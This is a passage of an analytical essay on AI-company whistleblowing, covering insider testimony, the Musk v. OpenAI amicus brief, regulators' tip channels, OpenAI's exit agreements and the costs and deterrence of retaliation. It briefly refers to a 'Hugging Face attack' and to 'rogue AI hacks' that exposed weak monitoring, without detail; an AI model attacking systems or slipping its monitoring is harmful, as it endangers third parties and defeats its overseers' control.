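The timing of the complaint fits the losing-faction account poorly. By June OpenAI had already said it was dropping the non-disparagement terms, so a group that only wanted to reverse the policy had less reason to act. The whistleblowers may still have wanted the SEC to punish the company, doubted that OpenAI had fixed everything, or hoped for a reward, since the SEC can pay people whose information leads to a large penalty.

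### Testimony and court filings

In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who had signed *A Right to Warn*, testified at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing with AI insiders. He said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Aschenbrenner had also complained about OpenAI's security, although he was worried about theft by different people. Congress could check Saunders's claim by demanding security records, which it couldn't do with a forecast about future models.

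Former staff have also gone to court. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, had sued over its plan to restructure. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in the case, *Musk v. OpenAI*, as friends of the court, people who offer a judge arguments or information without becoming parties. They argued that the nonprofit's control of the business was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that the company had used this structure to recruit staff. They had no right to demand documents, but they could present their arguments in a lawsuit that someone else had started and was paying for.

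The brief fits the losing-faction account better than Jones's letters or the SEC complaint do. Its signatories acted as a group while the plan could still change, and they took their argument to someone with power over the company. They also accepted an ally who had a commercial interest in OpenAI losing.

The following month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The two officials later permitted a modified restructuring and obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the agreements. The campaign thinks the most important concession is the one that requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. Other groups had also lobbied the attorneys general, so it is unclear how much the employees' brief contributed.

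Coxon, Kokotajlo and former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner testified at the New York City Council's hearing on 5 October 2026. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), Coxon said the companies moved fast and fixed things later, like start-ups, and that this was no way to build such a powerful technology. The three mostly gave opinions about the industry that at least two of them had already expressed in public.

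The council got more from its power over the companies. Its speaker, Julie Menin, said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Representatives of those three companies and Meta testified under oath. SpaceXAI sent nobody, even after the city issued a subpoena, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). The council may therefore have to enforce a subpoena to get a witness.

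Putting witnesses under oath didn't guarantee an answer either. When lawmakers asked about the researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, said she had not been involved and didn't know whether the company had fired them for sharing information. She added that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation, according to Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. OpenAI had sent a representative who could truthfully say she didn't know, so to learn more, the council would have had to summon someone who took part in the decision.

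Before the hearing, Menin invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Among the witnesses named in press reports, the only current employees were those the companies had sent. Former staff have less to lose and are freer to appear, but their knowledge of a company's latest models soon goes out of date. They may also have weaker legal protection. In November, a panel advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended extending the state's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

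Testimony can have more effect when the witness brings documents. Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook files showing that the company knew its products caused harm, and AIWI credits her testimony with shaping online safety laws in the European Union and Britain. AIWI supports whistleblowers and may overstate their influence, but Haugen's files let lawmakers read Facebook's own research. Lawmakers at the New York hearing mostly had to decide whether to trust the witnesses' judgement.

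### What agencies are known to have received

No AI company employee is publicly known to have made a report under California's SB 53 or to the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most capable models. Soon after the AI Office opened a channel for whistleblowers, Ganz and Koch suggested in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that American insiders might use it if California had no expert alternative.

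On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers who knew of dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct at AI companies to tell the state (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office offers a confidential online portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* advised companies to expect more whistleblowing as a result, but her appeal is not evidence that anyone has used the portal.

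There is also no public evidence that insiders prompted the FTC's inquiry. The agency opened it in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure can't have prompted it. An employee's tip, a customer's complaint or concerns raised by the agency's own staff could have. The FTC confirmed the inquiry but declined further comment, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

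It is also unclear whether employees gave the state information for California's November lawsuit against OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company "knowingly" developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). To prove this, the state will probably need evidence of what people inside the company knew. Employees may have given Bonta some, and SB 53 protects reports they make to his office. But the New York Times had already published the substance of two employees' warnings, so he could have made the allegation without a new source.

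Outsiders can detect some violations on their own. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone could notice that the assessments were missing, but if OpenAI had published false ones, an employee might have been the only person able to tell.

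### Why so few contacts are public

Confidentiality hides an unknown number of reports. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously, and all 16 reached the public through journalists. AIWI searched public sources such as news reports and congressional records, so it would miss an employee who quietly sent a memo to an attorney general. The 16 cases therefore don't show that staff prefer journalists to regulators. Outsiders knew about Jones because he published his letters, and about the SEC complaint because a senator's office shared a letter. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised totals of certain staff reports each year from 2027, which should provide the first count.

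Until then, the same secrecy may discourage other employees from reporting. They can see that the FTC received Jones's letter but not whether anyone there acted on it. If they take silence to mean failure, they will underestimate x, the chance that disclosure changes the decision, whenever agencies act without announcing it.

She may also have good reasons for a low estimate. The FTC deals with harm to consumers and the SEC with harm to investors, and neither has a routine procedure for delaying a risky model. American car safety regulators, by contrast, have a procedure for seeking recalls and engineers who can examine a car. AIWI says Lukasz Krupski's reports to American regulators about safety concerns at Tesla contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. The Trump administration did restrict some AI models in 2026, but it used export controls, which were not designed for responding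 to safety reports from staff.

The official who receives a report must also be able to understand it, check whether it is true and decide what to do. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of employees at leading AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't give the number of respondents, and people worried about whistleblowing may have been more likely to answer. Ganz and Koch also report that California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert, which suggests that his office also saw a need for more expertise.

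Staff also raise many of the most serious concerns without alleging a violation. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Bonta instead sued under a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and also alleged a public nuisance.

People who want an agency to act therefore tend to describe their concern as something the agency can punish. The OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about contracts, and Jones wrote to the FTC about marketing. This can get an agency's attention, but it may leave the original dispute unresolved. Suppose the researcher who lost the argument over monitoring discovers that her company has also exaggerated its safety tests to customers. She could report this to the FTC, which could make the company correct its claims, but the company could still launch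 the model with the same weak monitoring.

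## How often does a lost dispute lead to disclosure?

Nobody knows what share of people who lose a safety dispute at an AI company then take it outside. Calculating it would require knowing how many people lost a dispute over some period and how many of them disclosed anything. No public source gives either number.

The known cases come from people who went outside the company and attracted attention. They leave out researchers who lost an argument over a launch and said nothing more, or whose managers persuaded them that the monitoring was good enough. Overlooking these silent losers makes disclosure look more common than it is, while overlooking confidential reports to regulators makes it look rarer. The known cases also leave out people who won their disputes. Some of them may also go outside, for instance by telling a friend at METR how close the company came to a bad launch. If winners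 did this as often as losers, losing would not explain the disclosures.

The rate of disclosure also depends on whether it is counted per person or per dispute. Suppose a safety tester loses one argument a month for three years and then writes to a reporter. That is one disclosure for one person, but one for 36 disputes. People whose job is to object lose far more arguments than an engineer who objects once in a career, so a rate per dispute would make the testers look unusually discreet.

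### AIWI's 22 cases

AIWI has compiled the closest thing to a list of these cases. It looked for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. It has so far published 22, focusing on those about AI safety risks or the companies building the most advanced models. Six are named and 16 are anonymous. Five of the named cases are those of Gebru, Jones, Haugen, Krupski, and Kokotajlo with the other signatories of *A Right to Warn*. The sixth is that of Jack Poulson, who spent about a month seeking explanations inside Google about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, before he resigned and campaigned against it.

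When it announced the review, AIWI wrote that all six named cases began in internal channels, moved to external escalation, and led to some change at the company. In its case list, however, AIWI classes Haugen's case and *A Right to Warn* as external only, and says just that a majority of the six began inside. By that list, four of the six did. Counting informal arguments would make it five, because Kokotajlo had urged Altman to change course before leaving.

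The claim about change at the company is even weaker, because AIWI counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact. Almost any case famous enough to enter the review would qualify, even if the company changed nothing. Some changes were more concrete, such as Google dropping Dragonfly, but other employees were protesting too, and AIWI claims only that Poulson contributed. AIWI is inconsistent about Kokotajlo, crediting him in one place with a significant influence on SB 53 and saying in another that the direct link is unknown.

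Even if all six successes on AIWI's list are solid, they do not show that going outside usually works. The list would look the same if 200 people had gone outside and only those six had achieved anything. Disclosures that achieve nothing are less likely to become known, and so less likely to be among the 70 cases that AIWI started with. AIWI also asked the whistleblowers to check their case studies, though not all replied, and did not contact the companies. That is reasonable for a resource meant to help worried insiders, but it leaves out managers who might say that the employee had misunderstood the decision or had won most of what she asked for.

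Readers can't check whether the sources in the anonymous cases had tried internal channels and lost, because they don't know who the sources are. AIWI says that in every anonymous case those channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. Its *Anonymous Sources* explains that the 16 cases came from a set of 30, and that in one year they outnumbered all the named cases AIWI had documented across nearly a decade. Anonymous disclosure may well be growing, but the number of cases doesn't show how many people disclosed. One of the 16, about sexual images of children produced by xAI's chatbot Grok, came from more than 30 current and former workers. Six of the 16 concern OpenAI and five concern xAI, which could reflect more dissent at those companies or just more reporters covering them.

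### From three-quarters to a rate

In its report for the 2021 fiscal year, the SEC (2021) wrote that about 60% of recipients of its whistleblower awards were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. More than 75% of those insiders had either raised their concerns internally first or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew.

The 75% applies only to insiders, and comes to about 45% of all award recipients. Some of that 45% may have said nothing at work because they thought their boss already knew about the problem. An earlier SEC report (2019) gives a higher share who had told the company, seven out of eight, but it covers only those eight people.

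Award recipients are also a small and unusual group. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two individuals, and awards to 48 people. Most of the awards relate to tips from earlier years, so these numbers don't give a success rate, but very few tipsters ever enter the group behind the 75% figure. The SEC can also pay more to someone who used the company's own reporting system, which gives applicants a reason to use it and to mention that they did.

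Even a perfectly accurate version of the SEC figure would not measure how often losing a dispute leads to disclosure, because the SEC starts with people who went outside and checks whether they had first complained inside. Measuring that rate requires a count of everyone who lost a dispute. Suppose 40 employees of AI companies reported something outside, and 30 of them, the same three-quarters, had first lost a dispute inside. Those 40 cases would look the same whether 100 or 10,000 people had lost disputes in that period, but the share of losers who went outside would be 30% with 100 and only 0.3% with 10,000.

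The same 40 cases can't even show that losing a dispute makes disclosure more likely, because that also requires the disclosure rate among people who did not lose. The table uses an invented industry size of 20,000 staff and the same 40 people who went outside, 30 of whom had lost a dispute.

| Staff who lost a dispute | Losers who went outside | Others who went outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 0.05% |
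| 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 15,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The fact that three-quarters of the people who went outside had lost a dispute is impressive only if losing is fairly rare. If 100 staff had lost one, losing would look like an overwhelming cause of disclosure. If 15,000 had, they would be no more likely than their colleagues to go outside, and if more than that had, they would be less likely. Over a few years, most people who work on safety at a large company have probably lost at least one argument about it.

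### Evidence from other industries

Workplace surveys avoid part of this problem because they also include people who kept quiet. The *Global Business Ethics Survey 2023*, by the nonprofit Ethics & Compliance Initiative, covered employees in 42 countries. It found that 72% of those who had observed misconduct reported it, four percentage points more than in 2020. The Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) had put the U.S. rate at 65%, then a record.

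Neither number measures disclosure to outsiders. Jaeger explained on the legal news site JD Supra that the 72% includes reports made inside or outside the organisation, so telling a supervisor counts the same as writing to a regulator. The survey also asks about misconduct, and the researcher whose executive overruled her on a launch might truthfully answer that she had seen none.

To calculate the missing rate from the 72%, one would also need to know how many internal reports companies reject and how many of the people who lose then go outside. Out of 1,000 people who see misconduct, 720 report it. Suppose they all report it inside and their companies reject 40% of the reports, leaving 288 people who have lost. If between 1% and 20% of those people then go outside, that is between about three and 58 people. Both the 40% and the range are guesses, so a high overall reporting rate is compatible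 with almost nobody going outside or with dozens out of every 1,000 doing so.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, followed 30 whistleblowing cases from the first report to the last. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside their organization and half made it outside, while at least 83% made their last report outside.

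Both explanations of disclosure fit the drift outward, but not the even split at the start very well, since they imply that people complain inside first. The share who started inside, about half, is also well below the SEC's 75%, though the SEC included people who merely believed that their superiors knew. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons, and at least a third seemed to hold a grudge.

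Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful tips and favours famous cases. Only 13% of their whistleblowers sought anonymity, which they attribute largely to the sampling, since a named person makes a better news story. A study of corporate fraud supports their explanation, finding that 45% of employee whistleblowers did not identify themselves. The way a researcher finds cases can therefore change a result more than threefold, which is a good reason to be cautious about AIWI's comparison of named and anonymous cases.

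That fraud study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), selected its cases with unusual care. The three economists began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed dismissed suits, small settlements and other doubtful or irrelevant cases, leaving 216 alleged frauds. They searched for news coverage, finding about 800 articles per case, and used it to work out who had started the chain of events that exposed each alleged fraud. They credited the exposure of Enron's fraud to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal instead of Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. By the same rule, the Hugging Face attack exposed the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and the leaked emails only added to the story.

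Employees exposed 17% of the 216 frauds, or about 37, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. The 17% is a share of exposed frauds, so it doesn't measure how often employees who know about a fraud expose it. If 20 employees had known about each fraud (a number chosen only for illustration) and one had spoken up in each of the 37, fewer than 1% of those who knew would have exposed anything. Counting frauds that never came to light would lower the rate further.

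The study is more useful on what encourages employees to speak. They exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in all other industries. Healthcare companies get much of their income from the government, and an American law gives a person who exposes a fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The difference remained when the economists controlled for other features of the industries. They found no evidence that the job protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, had any effect. In their summary of the paper, Dyck and colleagues argued for similar rewards for exposing corporate fraud in general. But nobody recovers money when an executive approves a risky launch, so a percentage reward would do nothing for most people who lose a safety dispute.

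Another approach is to ask employees whether they would blow the whistle. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) tested whether such answers resemble real behaviour, pooling 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with what people said they would do than with whether they had blown the whistle. Something that makes employees say they would speak up may therefore have much less influence on whether they do.

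In *Intention without action?*, Oelrich (2021) pointed out that this comparison combined studies with different designs and lacked data on several factors. He surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia and compared hypothetical and actual decisions within one study. The same factors mattered in both, but fear of retaliation and the company's compliance measures, such as training and a code of conduct, affected real decisions more than hypothetical ones. This seems to contradict the 2005 result, although Oelrich examined fewer factors. In both studies, hypothetical answers misstated how much a factor matters. Oelrich also found no sign that senior or long-serving employees were more likely to report, which counts against Near and Miceli's expectation that power makes speaking up easier.

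A poll asking OpenAI's staff whether they would go to a regulator after losing a dispute could give some idea of what would influence their decision, but it would be a poor forecast of how many would go. It might also miss staff who are thinking of leaking, because they have good reason not to answer.

### Comparing the AI cases

Without a rate, the best remaining test is to compare the known AI cases with what the two accounts predict. The table covers 14 acts of disclosure or dissent about AI models and the companies that build them. It leaves out Haugen, Krupski and Poulson, whose cases were about a social network, a carmaker and a search engine. It also leaves out Wang, who reports being dismissed for a reason other than contact with outsiders. Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI had authorised the conversations described in their rows. In the third column, "indirectly" means the recipient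 could only put pressure on the company.

| Case | Did it follow a defeat? | Could the recipient alter the decision? | Was illegality alleged? | Had the person left? | Did several people act together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru's public posts, 2020 | Yes | Indirectly | No | Yes; she says Google fired her | No; colleagues joined later |
| Jones's letters about Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Yes, repeatedly | Partly; the FTC polices marketing | Hinted at; he named no law | No | No |
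| Aschenbrenner's document for outside researchers | Unclear; he says it was not about his security dispute | No | No | No | No |
| *A Right to Warn*, 2024 | Yes for Kokotajlo; unclear for others | Indirectly | No | Eight of 13 | Yes |
| SEC complaint about OpenAI's contracts, 2024 | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Leak about GPT-4o's testing, 2024 | Yes, for some staff | No; the model was already public | None reported | Unknown | Unknown |
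| Brief in *Musk v. OpenAI*, 2025 | Unclear | Yes, the court | It supported a legal challenge | Yes | Yes, 12 |
| Hitzig's essay, 2026 | Yes | Indirectly | No | Yes | No |
| Sharma's letter, 2026 | No specific defeat known | Indirectly | No | Yes | No |
| Coxon's posts, 2026 | No specific defeat known | Indirectly | No | Yes | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Unclear; managers signed too | Yes, the US government | No | No | Yes, over 1,000 |
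| Leak of the monitoring emails, 2026 | Yes, for two employees | Indirectly; the attack had happened | None reported | Unknown | Unknown |
| Korbak's contact with METR, 2026 | Yes, over METR's access | Indirectly | No | No | No |
| Balesni's contact with Greenblatt, 2026 | Unclear | Indirectly | No | No | Yes, he drafted the proposal with colleagues |

Six of the 14 cases clearly followed a lost dispute, and *A Right to Warn* followed one for at least one signatory. This is decent support for the one prediction the two accounts share. Nobody has shown that the source of either of the two leaks was among the people who lost. Sharma and Coxon may have lost disputes that they haven't described.

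The idea that people go outside only when they see a law being broken fits these cases poorly. Only the SEC complaint plainly alleged that the company had broken the law, though the brief supported a legal challenge and Jones's remarks about marketing came close to alleging a violation. We would expect this if the losing-faction account is right. But Near and Miceli also count immoral acts as wrongdoing, and by that definition Coxon saw wrongdoing, since he accused companies of gambling with people's lives. The cases are therefore evidence against the whistleblowing account only if it is limited to illegal acts.

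Neither account explains the choice of recipient well. Under the whistleblowing account, staff would go to someone with authority to correct the wrong, but only three of the 14 cases went to a body that could have ordered a change, and Jones's letter to the FTC is a partial fourth. Under the losing-faction account, they would go to a sympathetic ally with influence. The former employees who backed Musk's lawsuit did that, but a post on X reaches whoever happens to read it. Secrecy also distorts this comparison more than any other, because letters to newspapers become public and letters to regulators usually don't. Krupski's case, which the table omits, fits the whistleblowing account better, because he complained inside Tesla and then went to regulators who could seek a recall.

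The losing-faction account is weakest on group action. It predicts that a group will lose an argument together and then look for allies together, and no case in the table clearly shows this. *A Right to Warn* comes closest, but AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes a coalition that emerged after Kokotajlo had written publicly about his departure, so the group formed around an existing disclosure. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included some of the executives a losing faction would have been arguing against. The 12 former employees in the Musk case shared a view of OpenAI's structure, but nothing public shows that they had argued for it as a group while they worked there. Either leak could have come from a group without outsiders knowing.

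In five of the cases everyone involved had left the company, as had most signatories of *A Right to Warn*, but most of the insiders in Beri and Baker's sample reported while they still had the job. Neither account predicts this difference. The formula given earlier can explain it, because someone who has resigned has already lost some of what speaking out puts at risk. The difference may also be an illusion, because a researcher who resigns with a public warning makes news, while one who stays and quietly briefs a legislator doesn't.

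The known cases can't test the prediction about legal protection, because no employee is publicly known to have used SB 53. From 2027, California will publish totals for certain kinds of staff reports, but these won't show how many people lost a dispute and kept quiet.

Only the companies could supply that second number. OpenAI, for example, could record every objection its leaders overruled in a safety review and check later which objectors went outside. Staff might reasonably dislike this, because the record would also give the security team a list of suspects for any future leak.

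## What does speaking out cost an employee?

Staff on a security team's list of suspects can lose more than their salary. The formula given earlier combined everything an employee might lose by going outside the company into one quantity, C. An employee who has only ever objected to her own managers can suffer many of the same losses.

| Cost | How it arises | Does it fall on internal dissent too? |
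|---|---|---|
| Job and pay | The company dismisses her, or she resigns so that she can speak | Yes, a dismissal can follow an objection made only to colleagues or the board |
| Equity | Unvested shares lapse when she leaves, and exit terms can threaten vested ones | Yes for unvested shares; vested ones are most at risk if she leaves and criticises the company |
| Legal expense | She needs advice before disclosing, a defence if the company sues, or a lawyer to contest a dismissal | Less often, and mainly after a dismissal |
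| Career | Other employers hear that she is difficult or can't keep secrets | Yes, but fewer people hear about it |
| Immigration status | Her right to stay in the country depends on her job | Yes, if she loses the job |
| Influence over the work | She is no longer in the room for the next decision | Yes, managers can stop inviting her while she still works there |

Losing influence matters most to employees who took the job to make AI safer. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Each departure also leaves the remaining safety staff with one fewer ally in the next dispute.

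Nathan Labenz was not an OpenAI employee, but he belonged to the red team that looked for flaws in GPT-4. He thought the project was too small and the model's safeguards were ineffective. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says he consulted friends in AI safety and then went to OpenAI's board, and that OpenAI dropped him from the programme for doing so. This is his account alone. If it is right, he lost his influence and his access to the model he was worried about because he appealed to the company's highest authority.

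An employee's legal costs depend partly on whom she knows. Labenz says that AIWI can put insiders in touch with free lawyers and sometimes help pay for a case, but that more than 90% of the AI company staff in its survey couldn't name any organisation that supports whistleblowers. Someone who doesn't know about this help will assume that she must pay for everything herself. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig represented the organisers of *A Right to Warn* for free.

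Damage to a career is harder to predict, because speaking out can make a person more attractive to some employers. In a discussion started by the forum user simeon_c, one commenter argued that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should probably not hold a leadership position in AI safety. That view helps a researcher who wants to work at a nonprofit, but not an engineer who wants to join a rival company.

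### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit paperwork, departing staff risked losing equity they had already earned. Much of their pay came as units that entitled them to a share of the company's profits. According to Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who revealed the terms, staff agreed on joining that they would lose their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. In such a release, both sides usually give up legal claims against each other, so the requirement looked routine.

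The release that OpenAI gave departing staff included a ban on criticising the company. Piper, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, wrote that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. Staff therefore learned the full terms only as they left, and those who signed could not warn colleagues who left later.

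Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. In a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald, he valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million; Sayidali and colleagues put it at nearly $2 million. In the discussion that simeon_c started, Kokotajlo estimated the loss at about 85% of his family's net worth. If both his estimates are right, his family would have had about $300,000 left.

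Kokotajlo's refusal preserved only his right to criticise OpenAI, and he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. He wrote at the time that he wasn't sure what he would want to say or whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth to keep the option of speaking later, whereas the formula assumes that an employee has a particular disclosure in mind.

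OpenAI backed down within about a week of Piper's first article. On 23 May it told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, or terms against soliciting its staff or customers, according to NBC Los Angeles. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it unless the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. Whistleblowers still reported the agreements to the SEC that summer.

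Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity. According to Business Insider, Piper then published documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity. He approved the documents by signing them, though he may not have read every clause. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

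OpenAI's statement that it never took anyone's vested equity may well be true. But a threat that gets everyone to sign never has to be carried out, so the number of confiscations is a poor measure of the harm. Even after OpenAI promised not to cancel units, it could put weaker pressure on staff, because they could sell their units only at sales it organised. Someone who keeps her units but can't sell them can't use them to pay a lawyer.

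### Why motive is hard to prove

Piper could publish OpenAI's exit terms because they were written down, but a manager who fires an employee for their criticism has every reason not to record that motive.

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive and its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. She had opposed the "adult mode" that Altman announced for ChatGPT in October 2025, and Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised concerns about child safety. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the dismissal followed a leave of absence and that OpenAI cited an accusation of sex discrimination, which she denies. Thubron (2026) reports in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* that the company praised her contributions and said its decision had nothing to do with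 her views on adult mode or any other issue she had raised.

Thubron adds that OpenAI's advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked the company to reconsider adult mode. The council shared her objection, but that doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed her for it.

The accusation may be true and the only reason for the dismissal, or it may be a pretext. Her colleague may also have complained sincerely, and OpenAI may have treated the complaint more severely because she had become inconvenient. All three explanations fit the public record. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know when the colleague complained, whether the people who dismissed her resented her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other executives who faced similar accusations. OpenAI holds most of that evidence and has a legitimate reason not to publish it, which is the colleague's privacy.

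Retaliation can be hard to prove in any one case, even at a company that retaliates routinely. Suppose 50 employees object to a launch, and the company normally dismisses 4% of its staff each year for unrelated reasons. It would dismiss about two of the 50 without any retaliation. If it dismisses six that year, retaliation probably explains about four, but nobody can say which four. If any of the six claims retaliation, her claim is plausible, but so is the company's reply that it would have dismissed her anyway.

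A dissenter who has annoyed her managers in several ways also has to show which one they held against her. Aschenbrenner wrote his memo on OpenAI's security, and he says he also refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign, according to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*. Even if he could prove that his managers held a grudge, he would still have to show that it came from the memo and not from his refusal to sign.

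### Reported and proven retaliation

Surveys suggest that retaliation is common, but they mostly rely on employees' own judgement of why they were treated badly. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative reported in 2021 that 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they then suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. The rise is steep enough that some of it may reflect changes in the survey or its respondents rather than in managers' behaviour.

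Dyck, Morse and Zingales used a narrower definition in their study of corporate fraud. Among publicly named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said they were dismissed, resigned under pressure or lost significant responsibilities. Since nearly half of the 37 or so employees in the study were unnamed, this figure describes only about 20 people, all in cases big enough to make the news.

Far fewer people prove retaliation to an official. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, examined the first three years of job protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and found that only 3.6% of employees who complained to the Labor Department won at the first stage.

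The other 96% may still have been right about their employers. An official can reject a complaint because it arrived late or the law doesn't cover the company, without deciding why the employee lost her job. The studies also cover different people. Someone who says in a survey that her manager became cold after she reported a false expense claim would probably never file a federal complaint. Neither percentage therefore gives the true rate of retaliation, and none of these figures comes from AI companies.

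### Three budgets

Dismissal can cost one employee far more money than another and still harm her less. The table compares a senior researcher who can freely sell her vested shares, a junior employee on a work visa, and a contractor, assuming that each loses her position after speaking out. All figures are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Assumed cost | Senior researcher | Junior employee on a visa | Contractor |
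|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay, for reference | $500,000 | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| Pay lost while out of work | $125,000 (3 months) | $100,000 (6 months) | $40,000 (4 months) |
| Unvested equity that a new employer doesn't replace | $1,000,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Legal fees | $100,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Lower pay over the next two years | $200,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Moving abroad | $0 | $40,000 | $0 |
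| **Total** | **$1,425,000** | **$410,000** | **$100,000** |
| Savings, including shares she can sell | $6,000,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Total as a share of savings | 24% | 513% | 250% |

The senior researcher loses more than three times as much as the junior employee but can cover the loss from her savings. The junior employee loses five times what she has saved. In years of pay, the unit used for C earlier, the researcher still loses the most, at 2.9 years, compared with 2.1 for the junior employee and 0.8 for the contractor. Years of pay are therefore a poor guide to who can afford to speak out, because losing a year's salary is much harder on someone with $80,000 than on someone with $6 million.

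The researcher's position depends heavily on being able to sell her equity. If the company had never allowed a sale and she had only $600,000 in other savings, the same loss would be more than twice what she could spend. She would still need her employer's goodwill despite being rich on paper.

The junior employee is worse off than the dollar figures show because she has little time to find a new job. A foreign worker on an H-1B visa, which many technology companies use, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer to sponsor her, change her status or leave the country. In this budget, she doesn't find one in time. She might win a case against her former employer two years later, but by then she would have moved abroad, which money can't easily undo.

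The contractor loses the least but is often in the weakest position. Her client can let her contract end instead of dismissing her. Companies often do that for ordinary reasons, so she would find retaliation even harder to prove than an employee would.

Lost influence isn't in the budget because it has no obvious price. It may still be the senior researcher's main reason for not speaking out, because they can afford to lose the money but may be the only person in launch meetings who argues for a delay.

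### How one dismissal deters others

When an employee is dismissed for speaking out, the expected cost of speaking out rises for their colleagues. Suppose 50 employees each have a concern, value raising it at 0.3 of a year's pay, and think dismissal would cost them three years' pay. If they put the risk of dismissal at 2%, the expected cost is 0.06 of a year's pay, and all 50 speak out. If a colleague's dismissal raises their estimate to 15%, the expected cost is 0.45 of a year's pay, and none of them speaks out.

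A dismissal can deter other staff from speaking out even if it was justified, because they act on what they believe about it. A company that says it dismissed someone for sending a particular file to a rival deters people from sending files to rivals. If it gives only a general reason, staff have to guess what could get them dismissed, and cautious people will avoid more than the company intended.

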